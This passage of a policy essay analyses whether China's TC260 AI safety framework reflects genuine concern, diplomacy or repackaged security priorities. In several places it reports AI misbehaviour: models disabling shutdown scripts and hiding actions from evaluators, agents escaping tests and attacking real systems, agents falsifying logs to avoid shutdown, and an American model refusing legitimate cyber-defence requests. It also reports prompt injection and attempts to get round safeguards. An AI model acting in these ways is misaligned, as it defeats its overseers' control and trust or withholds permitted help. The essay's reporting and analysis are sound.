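2. Cyberattacks. Chen names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in which AI finds vulnerabilities on an industrial scale and fights other AI.
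3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, Chinese users paste sensitive material into foreign products, and popular open-source agents have flaws that let outsiders take over a device.
4. Technological monopoly. Certain countries use export controls, blacklists and closed systems to hold others back.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions can worsen bias and make it unclear who is responsible, while the law falls behind.
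6. Warfare. Chen cites the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel as evidence that AI is becoming a key actor on the battlefield.

None of the six headings is for loss of control or for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Lee also reports Chen's warning that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could spread quickly and trigger unrest. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig's post on a translation blog, gives the related example of networks that produce persuasive, apparently human text at industrial scale and could threaten the party's hold on power.

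Chen's remedies, which fit the diagnosis, include stronger party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presents them as a system for the "healthy and orderly development" of AI. Lee concludes that Chen sees security as the political condition that allows development to continue, and does not want to slow it down.

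*Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same essay. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote the article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article concentrates on Chen's fifth remedy, which is to fully enforce the cybersecurity and counter-espionage laws and speed up special legislation on AI research, development and use. Hengesbaugh asks what would happen to Chinese developers whose agent escaped its test environment and hacked a government agency, and guesses that they "wouldn't fare very well". On this view, a party that dislikes losing control has a reason to restrain AI, so the United States could regulate its own companies without assuming that China would race ahead unchecked.

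Lee and Hengesbaugh agree about the party's motive but disagree about where it leads. The text supports Lee better, because the offences Chen mentions in the passage Hengesbaugh quotes are data theft and harmful information, while the escaped agent is Hengesbaugh's own example. That example is still hard to dismiss, because the Cybersecurity Law's higher fines could plausibly apply to a company whose agent damaged critical systems, whether or not anyone intended them as AI law, and even an official who cared only about political order would want to punish the company.

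We should also be careful about treating Chen as a spokesman for Chinese AI policy. China Leadership Monitor explains that the Ministry of State Security has prominent "political security" duties alongside counter-espionage, so we would expect its minister to begin with political security. Chen did much the same in an April 2026 article about threats to China in general. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) reports that the article listed foreign-backed subversion first and the technology contest last.

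Most of the September essay's concerns also appear in Chen's earlier writing. Liu reports in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* that Chen wrote for the same magazine in 2023 about cyberattacks, data leaks and AI-driven cognitive warfare, and called online rumours the most common hazard. Jiang (2025) reports in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* that in another essay two years later, Chen described foreign efforts to suppress China's technology industry as the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. The first four categories of 2026 all have counterparts in these two essays, so Chen seems to have fitted AI into an existing list of worries.

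Chen and TC260 share many concerns, including cyberattacks, leaks and illegal content, and both complain about export controls. But TC260 also warned about models that resist shutdown and AI that improves itself, neither of which has a heading in Chen's list. If TC260 had only wanted to restate the security establishment's priorities, it could have written something much more like Chen's essay.

Two articles published on 14 September could give readers very different impressions of China. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) covered Chen's essay, while The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers had warned about. Both headlines were fair, because different parts of the Chinese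 government were worried about different things.

### The argument from *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", makes repackaging easy. Chen's first category refers to political, institutional and ideological security, and each of these terms ends in *anquan*, the word TC260 uses in the Framework's title. Lee argues that the word blurs the boundaries between frontier risk, public safety and regime security. An official who calls for more AI *anquan* could be thinking of deepfakes made by dissidents.

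The double meaning of *anquan* is a good reason not to read much into the Framework's English title, but it doesn't show that the drafters were disguising anything. Repackaging would mean giving an old concern a new name, and the drafters kept the existing one, which is the ordinary Chinese word for a broad category. The subject may seem to change only because a translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

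The ambiguity also disappears in the more specific passages. TC260 describes models that alter shutdown scripts and hide their actions from evaluators, and neither behavior is about political speech, whichever meaning of *anquan* applies. "Human control" is harder to interpret, since the party could regard itself as the proper representative of humanity. None of the five principles in version 3.0 mentions the party, although TC260 might have left it out for foreign readers, since the document has an official English translation.

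In practice the two meanings of control overlap. A model that disables its own shutdown script has escaped the party's control as well as everyone else's, so a party that wants to stay in power has a selfish reason to prevent it. The meanings differ when a model obeys its user and writes a banned political pamphlet, which a censor would call a failure of control but a frontier safety researcher would not. TC260's examples of uncontrolled behaviour resemble the shutdown case.

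### What older priorities do not explain

The CAC can put content control first and still be sincere about its other concerns. Governments routinely rank one danger above another and work on both, which is roughly how Sheehan and Singer describe China's position. Supporters of the repackaging reading therefore need to show that the new passages restate the old concerns, because the CAC's order of priorities does not establish this.

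The repackaging claim is plausible for a good part of the text, including, unexpectedly, the passages on weapons. Version 1.0's remedies closely resemble how a content regulator handles forbidden political material, by filtering it, restricting the service and identifying the user. This may help explain why TC260 later described weapons knowledge as something that might leak. But the danger itself is new to content regulation, as censors could justify rules on training data without considering whether amateurs might build missiles.

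Autonomous hacking is the hardest case to classify. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company's servers has both breached cybersecurity and escaped its developer's control. TC260 lists autonomous hacking as a threat to cybersecurity and blames it partly on poor isolation and monitoring. Security engineers have used isolation and monitoring for decades, and frontier laboratories rely on them to contain their models. A cybersecurity committee could therefore arrive at a real loss-of-control problem through its ordinary work, without borrowing foreign ideas or disguising domestic aims as AI safety.

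Some Chinese experts think the old regulatory tools are no longer enough. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that traditional management mechanisms fit AI poorly and that defences against its risks are still exploratory. In the television interview reproduced by 杭州网, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the physical reach of AI agents a "structural" change for regulators, who used to deal mostly with real-world behaviour and information that people had moved online. Wen's point counts against the view that version 3.0 is mainly about content, but less against the view that it is mainly about cybersecurity, which has long covered attacks on power stations and factories.

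The Framework's concern with deceptive models is harder to explain as content control. TC260 chose the examples that frontier safety researchers use, such as refusing to shut down, which have no particular connection with what a model says about politics. A censor does have some use for the concept of deception, because a model that gave approved political answers in an inspection and forbidden ones afterwards would make content testing worthless, but if that had been TC260's worry, such a model would have been the obvious example.

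The references to human survival in principle 1.1 and to AI's "self-accelerating" development in the preface have even less to do with the CAC's older work. But these passages are also among those with the least practical detail, and the first new danger the preface lists is automated cyberattacks, which the CAC knows how to regulate. The CAC's background may therefore better explain which risks have detailed remedies than which risks the Framework includes.

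## What evidence could separate the three readings

Supporters of the concern, diplomacy and repackaging readings can all find sentences in the Framework that fit their view, so quoting more of it is unlikely to settle the argument. Events that we would expect under one reading but not another would be more useful evidence.

### Where the readings disagree

The readings disagree first about the intended audience. If the diplomacy reading is right, TC260 wrote the passages on catastrophe for foreigners. Logogram applies a similar test to three Chinese scientists who have warned about AI. It finds that most of their warnings were in Chinese, and that many were in speeches given to exclusively Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. This would be an unlikely way to fool foreigners. However, Logogram accepts that an expert may be repeating an assigned message, or may want to join a global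 class of technical visionaries. The Framework is weaker evidence against the diplomacy reading because it has an official English translation. Internal Chinese documents on loss of control would be better evidence.

The readings also differ on how high catastrophic risk ranks. TC260 openly puts innovation first, which is compatible with the concern reading. But a real concern about catastrophic risk should sometimes prevail when it conflicts with another aim. If the passages are only for show, or only restate older priorities, that concern should give way whenever the conflict is serious.

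This ranking is hard to judge from conversations. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Graylin and Triolo drew different conclusions after attending the same AI conference in Shanghai in July. Graylin, whose contacts included people close to the regulators, concluded that officials still cared mainly about information security and content. Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" about safety and was particularly impressed by Shanghai AI Lab's work. Both could be right about the people they met.

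"Human control" could mean that engineers can stop a runaway model (the concern reading) or that regulators can police what a model tells its users (the repackaging reading), as Lee's question "whose control?" suggests. A diplomat may prefer to leave the phrase vague so that more governments can agree to it. The content of a safety test can show which meaning applies. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that violations of "core socialist values" head a list of 31 risks in the CAC's required tests. A model that disables its own shutdown script could pass a test of that kind.

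Finally, the three readings differ on whether the text leads to action. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* looks at CnAISDA, the association that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, which in late 2025 had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The article suggests watching whether CnAISDA takes on domestic work, such as testing models, and whether Chinese developers keep their voluntary commitments. Such action would be evidence against the diplomacy reading. It would be evidence against the repackaging reading only if it addressed new dangers, because a regulator with old priorities would also write and enforce standards.

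### Why stronger warnings settle little

All three readings predict that TC260's warnings would become more alarming between 2024 and 2026, because AI systems did more alarming things in those years. That behavior would worry a sincere drafter, give diplomats more to discuss and give a cybersecurity regulator new hazards to list.

The vocabulary was also easy to find. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that Western essays on the subject are freely accessible in China, and that academics, journalists and company researchers absorb foreign debates and bring them into the regulatory process. A phrase could therefore reach a TC260 draft even if no senior official was worried about the risk it describes.

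Diplomats sometimes used the language first. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", in a speech that MIRI quotes. TC260 recommended kill switches two years later. Its engineers may well have thought of them independently, as most engineers would, but the recommendation is weak evidence of whether they were worried about the technology or repeating diplomatic language.

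The framework's wording is still some evidence. The technical detail in version 3.0 is more likely under the concern reading than under the other two. If TC260 deleted the passages on loss of control next year, that would also be quite informative. But the three versions are not independent evidence, because a committee revising its own document tends to keep what is already there.

### Costly signals

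A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would be unlikely to take because it gives up something of value. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies such signals by when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what happens later. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the scheme to AI:

- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start and cannot recover the money, as when a government builds facilities for testing models.
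- Tied hands: the sender pays only if it backs down, as when it makes a public promise to test models and would lose face by breaking it.
- Instalment costs: the sender commits itself to future payments, such as the cost of continuing to verify AI systems.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays at the start but can recover the cost over time through its later actions. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models.

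The Framework ties China's hands only slightly. Foreign governments could accuse Beijing of hypocrisy if it ignored the document, but the document is voluntary, and it would be hard to say what would count as breaking an undertaking to "actively study" norms. In Quek's experiments, three of the four types of costly signal were more credible than free signals only when the cost was high. The fourth type, reducible costs, increased credibility even when the cost was low. If this applies to governments, a third alarming document may add little to the credibility of the first two. However, the experiments measured whether people found a signal credible, not whether the sender was sincere.

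One of the valuable things China could give up is time, by holding back a leading Chinese model. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. A government that sees AI this way would not hold back such a model just to improve its image.

Open-weight models are also valuable, partly for safety. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers promote them as tools that cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and use for defence. During the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, an American model refused requests for help with cyber defence, and the defenders instead used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Limits on such models would therefore have drawbacks even for officials who cared only about security.

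Reporting an incident has different drawbacks. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) points out that reporting a failure can make everyone safer, but the party that reports it bears the drawbacks and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. The article also describes the wider race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country fears that slowing down will let the other get ahead, so even a very worried government might refuse to slow down alone.

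Offers to cooperate usually require less of the country making them. Graylin heard support in Shanghai for an international standard for safety evaluations, and for an incident-reporting scheme modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. Sceptics reply that such offers require little of Beijing and a lot of Washington. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about China's motives, but that the arrangements could still be useful if they gave each side a new way to check on the other. That is a good reason to accept an offer, but the offer is weak evidence of why China made it.

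### What each reading predicts

The predictions below are judgements, and a supporter of any of the readings might reasonably change a few of them.

| Event | If concern is the main motive | If diplomacy is | If repackaging is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before release | Tests for dangerous abilities, with consequences for failing | Well-publicised tests, mostly voluntary | Mandatory tests, mainly of content, data and network security |
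| A regulator delays or refuses a release | Occasionally over loss of control, with or without publicity | Very rarely, and only if foreigners will hear of it | Over banned content, leaks or ordinary security flaws |
| Limits on open weights | For the most capable models, at home as well as abroad | Unlikely, because openness appeals to other countries | Possible, if users keep removing content controls |
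| Public money for loss-of-control research | Steady funding with technical goals | Conferences and a few joint projects | Funding for filters and conventional cybersecurity instead |
| Incident sharing with rivals | Prompt reports, including embarrassing Chinese cases | A formal channel that China seldom uses | Reports mainly of attacks by people |
| Power to inspect unreleased models | A technically capable body gets it | No such power, since a representative body is enough | Existing content and security inspectors get it |
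| A national study of AI's dangers to China | Many agencies contribute, and later plans use the findings | A translated report that appears before a summit | A study mostly of rumours, leaks and hacking |
| Talks with the United States collapse | Work on loss of control continues | The work shrinks or stops | Work on content and cybersecurity continues much as before |

The details matter more than the headings, because a mandatory test would fit either concern or repackaging until we saw its questions. The last event is unusual because it would remove much of the diplomatic reward but leave the danger in place, so continued work on loss of control would be hard to explain as diplomacy.

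Limits on open weights would need especially careful interpretation. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export controls on advanced models, but laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. Graylin suggests that the laboratories had not yet heard of the plan, that officials disagreed, or that the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded. Anyone can copy published weights across a border, so even a trade restriction could end open publication. If Chinese companies could still obtain the weights without safety conditions, the motive for the restriction would probably be to protect a national asset.

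### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much more we can learn from an act than from a text. Suppose we start by treating concern, diplomacy and repackaging as equally likely to be the main motive for the passages on catastrophic risk. Suppose also that the probability of a text as alarming as TC260's is 0.9 if the motive was concern, 0.8 if it was diplomacy and 0.6 if it was repackaging.

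Because the three readings start with equal odds, the new probability of concern is 0.9 divided by the sum of the three figures, 2.3, or about 39%. Diplomacy comes to 35% and repackaging to 26%. Three years of increasingly serious warnings have therefore raised the probability of concern by only about six points, from 33%.

Suppose a regulator blocks a release within the next two years, explicitly because of loss of control. We might give this a chance of 0.3 if the main motive is concern, 0.03 if it is diplomacy and 0.05 if it is repackaging. Multiplying these by the earlier figures gives 0.27, 0.024 and 0.03, and dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the new probabilities. If no such block happens, we multiply the earlier figures by 0.7, 0.97 and 0.95 instead.

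| Evidence so far | Concern | Diplomacy | Repackaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Alarming text | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Alarming text, then a block | 83% | 7% | 9% |
| Alarming text, then no block | 32% | 39% | 29% |

If the government blocked even one release, concern would become by far the most likely motive, because a block is ten times as probable under concern as under diplomacy. The absence of a block is only weak evidence about motive, because even a worried government would probably not block a release in any given period. It might not consider any model dangerous enough, or it might choose a gentler remedy. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to a Reuters story that CNA carried, so they may expect monitoring and rules to be enough.

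The result for "no block" depends heavily on the 0.3 chance we gave a worried government of blocking a release. If that chance were 0.7, the lack of a block would reduce the probability of concern to about 17%, with diplomacy at 48% and repackaging at 35%. Someone who thinks China's inaction is strong evidence against concern therefore needs to show that a worried government would have acted by now. This becomes easier to argue as models become more dangerous.

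The three versions of the Framework are also not independent evidence. Applying the first set of figures three times would raise concern to 50%, mostly by counting the same committee's habits repeatedly.

### The climate precedent

Kyle Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that China's leaders came to treat climate change as their own problem in the late 2000s, after years of seeing it as mostly someone else's. Chan wants the same shift on AI and thinks it can happen even if Chinese policymakers do not expect superintelligence soon.

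China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but it resisted binding limits on emissions. Its economy was growing so fast that peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%. Some Chinese commentators described climate policy as a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back. The foreign ministry later interpreted Amodei's proposal to slow AI similarly.

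Chan credits much of the change to a four-year government study involving twelve agencies. Published in 2006, it found that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011, China made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan. Public denial of climate change stopped after that, although Chan leaves open whether censors played a part.

The climate chronology suggests that diplomacy is weak evidence of how seriously China takes a problem. Joining the international climate panel was a poor sign, since China spent eighteen years on it before publishing its own assessment. The Carnegie Endowment describes a similar early stage for AI, in which Chinese participation at Bletchley and Chinese signatures on a statement about extinction helped make safety a legitimate policy subject in China. But a refusal was not very informative either. In 2007, a year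 after the climate assessment, President Hu Jintao was still saying that rich countries should cut emissions first and that development was the top priority for poorer ones.

Chan's best evidence that the concern was sincere is China's effort to move away from coal. If China only wanted energy security, it would have little reason to do this, because it has plenty of coal and imports much of its oil and gas. Its efforts to reduce emissions from steel and cement are also hard to explain by energy security alone. An analyst of the Framework needs to find acts in AI that the rival explanation similarly fails to explain.

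### Where the comparison fails

Climate policy gave China products to export. Li (2026), in *Made in China*, recalls that the only electric vehicles in sight at the 2025 UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, came from two Chinese manufacturers, BYD and Great Wall Motors. Building more of them served both commercial and climate goals. There may be some money in testing AI models, but there is no comparable export market for withholding a model from release.

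The remedy for climate change was also much clearer. *An Accidental Climate Revolution* (Ding 2026, written with Deborah Seligsohn) describes a long climate slideshow that Al Gore gave to 300 people in Beijing in 2010. Almost everyone who asked a question wanted to know the solution, and Gore could offer only vague remarks about wind and solar power. China went on to build both on an enormous scale. A Chinese official who asked the same question about loss of control today would get a list of research problems rather than a technology that factories could produce.

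The evidence of harm differs too. The 2006 assessment could cite worsening droughts inside China, whereas a catastrophic loss of control over AI might come with little warning, and there are no past cases to study. Outsiders can also count wind turbines and coal plants more easily than they can find out why a laboratory delayed a model. Governments may not have eighteen years to change their position on AI.

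Ding also gives a less flattering account of how China reached its position on climate. China has little appetite for leading through bold pledges and agenda-setting. It kept a low profile at Belém and made a modest pledge, while installing more wind and solar power each year than the rest of the world combined. On this account, China did more than it said, whereas the diplomacy reading of the Framework assumes that strong words conceal a lack of action. The climate case is therefore a reason to examine conduct as well as official language, but it does not establish whether that language is more likely to overstate or understate what China does.

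### Secrecy, rivalry and mixed motives

Secrecy mainly makes the absence of reported blocks weaker evidence. Suppose outsiders would hear of only half of all blocked releases, whatever the motive. A block they heard about would be as informative as before, but if they heard of none, the probabilities of the three readings would be about 36%, 37% and 27%, almost the same as after the text alone. A leaked block would count particularly against the diplomacy reading, because a government seeking credit for caution would have announced it.

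Rivalry between agencies makes it hard to treat any single act as China's considered view. Triolo notes that Beijing often governs important technologies through overlapping institutions. One might propose a new test to increase its budget, and another might oppose it to protect an industry, with neither thinking much about the risk. Their tests also differ. Chen (2026), in the South China Morning Post report *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, described a state-led benchmark that addressed data leaks and hallucinations. By then, CAICT had already added deception and loss of control to its own benchmark.

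Shanghai AI Lab would be a natural choice to inspect unreleased models, but it also develops its own, so its competitors might see a new power to inspect their models as a commercial advantage for the lab. Triolo found little public evidence that the lab could demand such access. A decision that placed real burdens on several agencies and companies would be better evidence of concern among top leaders than one that pleased the agency proposing it.

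Many actions would serve several motives. Punishing a company whose agent hacked a government agency, as in Hengesbaugh's example, would be consistent with all three readings, since diplomats could also mention it to the Americans. We would learn only that the state punishes intrusions into its networks, which few people doubt.

Clearer evidence would come from how regulators treated a politically obedient model that failed a test for loss of control. Such a model would answer every question about Taiwan as the censors wished, protect its users' data and sell well, but it would also interfere with attempts to shut it down. Delaying its release would cost money and lose time against American competitors, and an unannounced delay would bring no diplomatic credit. If regulators delayed it anyway, that would suggest they were concerned about loss of control itself.

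## Whether the warnings have become standards, tests and law

TC260 has warned about AI escaping human control since 2024. Its Framework has led to a good deal since then, but mostly through the passages on labelling, data and cybersecurity. Those on catastrophic risk have led mainly to plans, research reports and a few tests. As far as the public rules show, if a Chinese developer found in December 2026 that its new model interferes with attempts to shut it down, it could still release the model without first convincing a regulator that it had fixed the problem.

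The legal force of a Chinese standard depends on its type. Companies must follow a mandatory national standard. A recommended standard is voluntary unless a law or a regulator refers to it, and guidance documents and practice guides carry even less weight.

### From the Framework to standards

In January 2025 TC260 published a draft AI Safety Standards System for comment, as a plan for turning version 1.0 into standards. AI Safety in China (2025) describes the draft as a high-level map of 24 current and future standards. TC260 had already approved or started some of them, including work on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and intended to write new ones on loss of control, alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intended), risk assessment, agents and guardrails. The newsletter lists no frontier items on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which version 1.0 had treated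 more fully than loss of control.

The plan is not binding, but it fits slightly better with TC260 being concerned about loss of control than with it raising the subject for diplomatic reasons. If TC260 had mentioned loss of control only to please foreigners, it would have had little reason to include it in a work programme for Chinese engineers.

Labelling was the first of the Framework's proposals to become binding. Rules from the CAC and the industry ministry took effect a year after version 1.0 called for labelling standards. Sequences like this lead Sheehan and Singer to treat the voluntary Framework as a possible preview of later standards. The first national standards on AI security, which TC260 finished in 2025, dealt with current harms, as the labelling rules did.

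This order only slightly favours the repackaging reading, because labels are easier to standardise. An engineer can check whether a file contains a hidden label, but there is no agreed threshold for passing a test of loss of control. Weapons are a fairer comparison because frontier developers already test whether their models help amateurs make them. TC260 could have planned a standard on such tests without waiting for new science.

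Of the planned items, a guide to building AI safety guardrails was the most relevant to loss of control. In early 2025 it was unclear whether anyone was working on it. By April 2026 guardrails were one of six priorities that TC260 had published for the year, according to AI Safety in China. The others were the grading of AI applications, companies' security capabilities, human-like interactive services, agents, and data protection. This looks like progress, although "guardrail" can also mean a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing a banned subject.

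Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety working group, asked the group at its first meeting in March 2026 to anticipate frontier risks. The group's mandate includes proposing a structured system of safety standards, but TC260 had not yet updated its 2025 plan to match version 2.0. Concordia AI suggested watching whether and when it did. Concordia AI reports in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) that it has since joined the working group, which gives it a better view of the work and a stake in it.

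The standard on grading could matter more than any of these, because regulators can attach duties to a grade. TC260 opened it for drafting in September 2025, the month in which version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk, and put it at the top of its list of priorities the following April. Its title refers to AI applications, which suggests that it will cover systems in use. If so, a highly capable but unreleased model might have no grade. China has also long sorted computer networks into five levels of protection, so the method is familiar to a cybersecurity committee. Until we can see what raises a system's grade, the standard fits the repackaging reading at least as well as the concern reading.

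In March 2025 the industry ministry's technical committee on AI also published a draft guide, which schedules standards on interpretability, risk classification and agents within two to three years. TC260's draft gave no schedule for loss of control. The ministry's deadline has not yet passed, and its standards would be industry standards, which rank below national ones.

TC260 acted faster on emergencies, publishing a practice guide on AI incidents a week after version 2.0, but the guide left out loss of control. Its details help explain the omission. According to Concordia AI, companies grade an incident by the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the social harm. TC260's example for the top grade is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and its example for the second grade is a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The company should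 then contain the problem, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators of significant incidents.

Suspending a service would not stop an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere. The guide is also for companies that provide AI services, so a developer whose unreleased model had broken out of a test might reasonably think it did not apply. TC260 closely followed China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents and left out the danger those standards did not cover. The guide fits the repackaging reading better than any other document that has followed the Framework.

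### Rules for agents

The government has moved much faster on AI agents, largely because of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. OpenClaw can run commands and use files and tools across a network with system-level permissions, so an attacker who takes it over gains a great deal. The response went from warnings to a plan for a mandatory standard in under six months:

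| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal force | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| February and March | Warnings about OpenClaw | Advice | The industry ministry's vulnerability database, CNCERT-CC, the Ministry of State Security |
| Spring | Practice guide on deploying OpenClaw safely | Draft guidance | TC260 |
| Spring | 90-page report on agent safety, with eight proposed standards | None | TC260 |
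| May | Joint guidelines on agents | Official policy, in general terms | The CAC and other agencies |
| July | Seven standards on how agents identify and work with one another | Guidance | National standards bodies |
| July | Approval to draft basic security requirements for agent applications | Mandatory once in force | The CAC, with China Mobile leading the drafting |

The early warnings were mostly about ordinary security. CNCERT-CC warned that hidden instructions in a web page could make the OpenClaw agent leak data, and that the agent might misread what its user wanted. The Ministry of State Security warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The ministry's guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", was widely discussed on Chinese social media.

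TC260's report goes a little further. The committee looks at how an agent perceives, plans, remembers and acts, and identifies 11 threats. Most are near-term problems, such as leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems. But the committee recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would be useful against an agent that had stopped following instructions. TC260 wants to develop six of its eight proposed standards within one to two years. A general security framework is the most likely to appear first.

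The CAC's guidelines of May 2026 list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities. The phrase could mean an agent that resists its operators or one that malfunctions, so it only slightly favours the concern reading. According to The Straits Times, developers must become better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The abilities required of developers would help with either kind of agent, but a requirement to become "better" is hard to enforce.

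The July standards on connections between agents cover identity codes, identity management and the use of tools, among other things. *网信产业动态周报 第29期* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026), a weekly digest from a state engineering centre for industrial control security, presents them mainly as a way to make different companies' agents compatible and trustworthy to one another. An identity code could also help investigators trace an agent that attacked somebody, if the agent kept using it.

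The mandatory standard is the most important item on the list. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报 第30期* (2026) reports that China's national standards authority approved the project in July and that it covers agents serving the public. The report calls this the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security. Unlike the Framework, the finished standard would bind companies, and the CAC would oversee it.

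Researchers at China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company leading the drafting, and at a Beijing university have studied the problem that most worries frontier safety researchers. They put ten frontier models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour, but shifted it from strategic deception towards breaking rules and openly rationalising it.

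China Mobile is so large that the people drafting the standard may never have met the people who wrote the paper. But they can consult the research and the appendix on agents in version 3.0, which TC260 published two months after the project's approval. If the standard requires companies to test whether an agent conceals its actions or resists being stopped, that will be strong evidence for the concern reading. If it covers only permissions, plug-ins and leaks, the repackaging reading will be more plausible.

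### What the state tests

CAICT runs the most prominent state-backed tests. Until February 2026, its benchmark covered content, resistance to attack and ordinary applications. That month CAICT added categories for frontier risks, agents, and particular industries such as energy and finance. The frontier category covers deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and self-awareness.

CAICT has been slower to publish results on these subjects. Its original 2024 benchmark was also fairly broad, but in 2025 CAICT published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and according to the newsletter, it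 was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results. CAICT has usually published scores without naming the models, so a bad score has few consequences for the developer.

CAICT has shown that it can measure a dangerous ability directly. In November 2025, it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). According to Concordia AI, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when faced with advanced techniques for getting round their safeguards. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

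This is similar to how a frontier developer tests whether a model helps amateurs, and the figures are worrying. But in a frontier safety framework, a high rating would require the developer to add safeguards or stop. CAICT is a think tank and cannot order a company to do either. The models were also open-source, so CAICT could at best influence the next ones. The focus on cyberattacks slightly favours the repackaging reading, since they are the catastrophic risk that Chinese regulators know best.

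Hu Naying, a deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, disclosed more relevant tests in October 2026. Foreign companies had reported that their models broke out of test environments, and CAICT tried to reproduce the behaviour. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu writes that some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. CAICT also found that a model may widen the scope of its operations when something blocks its goal. TC260 took its examples in version 3.0 from industry reports, so CAICT's tests are better evidence that someone in the Chinese system is checking for such behaviour. Hu gives no figures and names no models, so it is unclear whether any of them were Chinese.

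Hu cautions that testers sometimes switch off the protections that ordinary users' products have, and that behaviour that resembles deception does not prove that a model has intentions like a person's. But Hu also warns developers not to rely on a model's good behaviour, and says that instructing a model not to go online is no substitute for disconnecting it from the network.

A single test before release can miss what happens when a company later updates a model, connects it to new tools or gives it more permissions. Hu admits that China's methods for testing during development, assessing dangerous forms of autonomy and monitoring models after release still need work. For highly autonomous models, Hu wants stronger independent testing before release and a new assessment after each major change. These are recommendations, but a frontier safety researcher would agree with nearly all of them.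 They are probably the closest match in method between a Chinese state institution and frontier practice.

The industry ministry's own benchmark work in July 2026, on data leaks and hallucinations, was more conventional and better fits the repackaging interpretation. China's voluntary standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage outside bodies testing and auditing open models, but they don't require developers to give outsiders access.

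The CAC's required content tests show that China's regulators can make a test compulsory, but they have not publicly required one for loss of control.

### How high the risk ranks

In the same November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control "medium-low" because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The report also shows what would raise the ranking, since it gave high priority to risks that were serious, likely and already present in current systems. The low category covered risks such as those from experimental applications that had not yet threatened the physical world.

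CAICT's method partly counts the same consideration twice, because it scores technological maturity and likelihood separately even though immature technology is one of the main reasons to think a harm unlikely. The method would also put loss of control in the top category only after it had appeared in working systems, when prevention might be much harder. CAICT recommended monitoring in the meantime, which is sensible if the warning signs come early enough.

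Some of them may have come already. If CAICT applied its method to the behaviour Hu described eleven months later, the scores for likelihood and maturity would presumably rise. CAICT could still treat agents that escape a test as a different problem from a human-level system escaping human control, and keep the second at medium-low. The original ranking is evidence against a strong version of the concern reading, that Chinese experts broadly agree the danger is urgent. It is little evidence for the diplomacy reading, because a body trying to impress foreign safety researchers would not have published it.

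The CAC itself gave loss of control a more prominent place in September 2026. When Concordia AI reported on 10 September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risk, it was probably referring to a press conference nine days earlier. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) carries the remarks of Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, who listed five kinds of AI risk:

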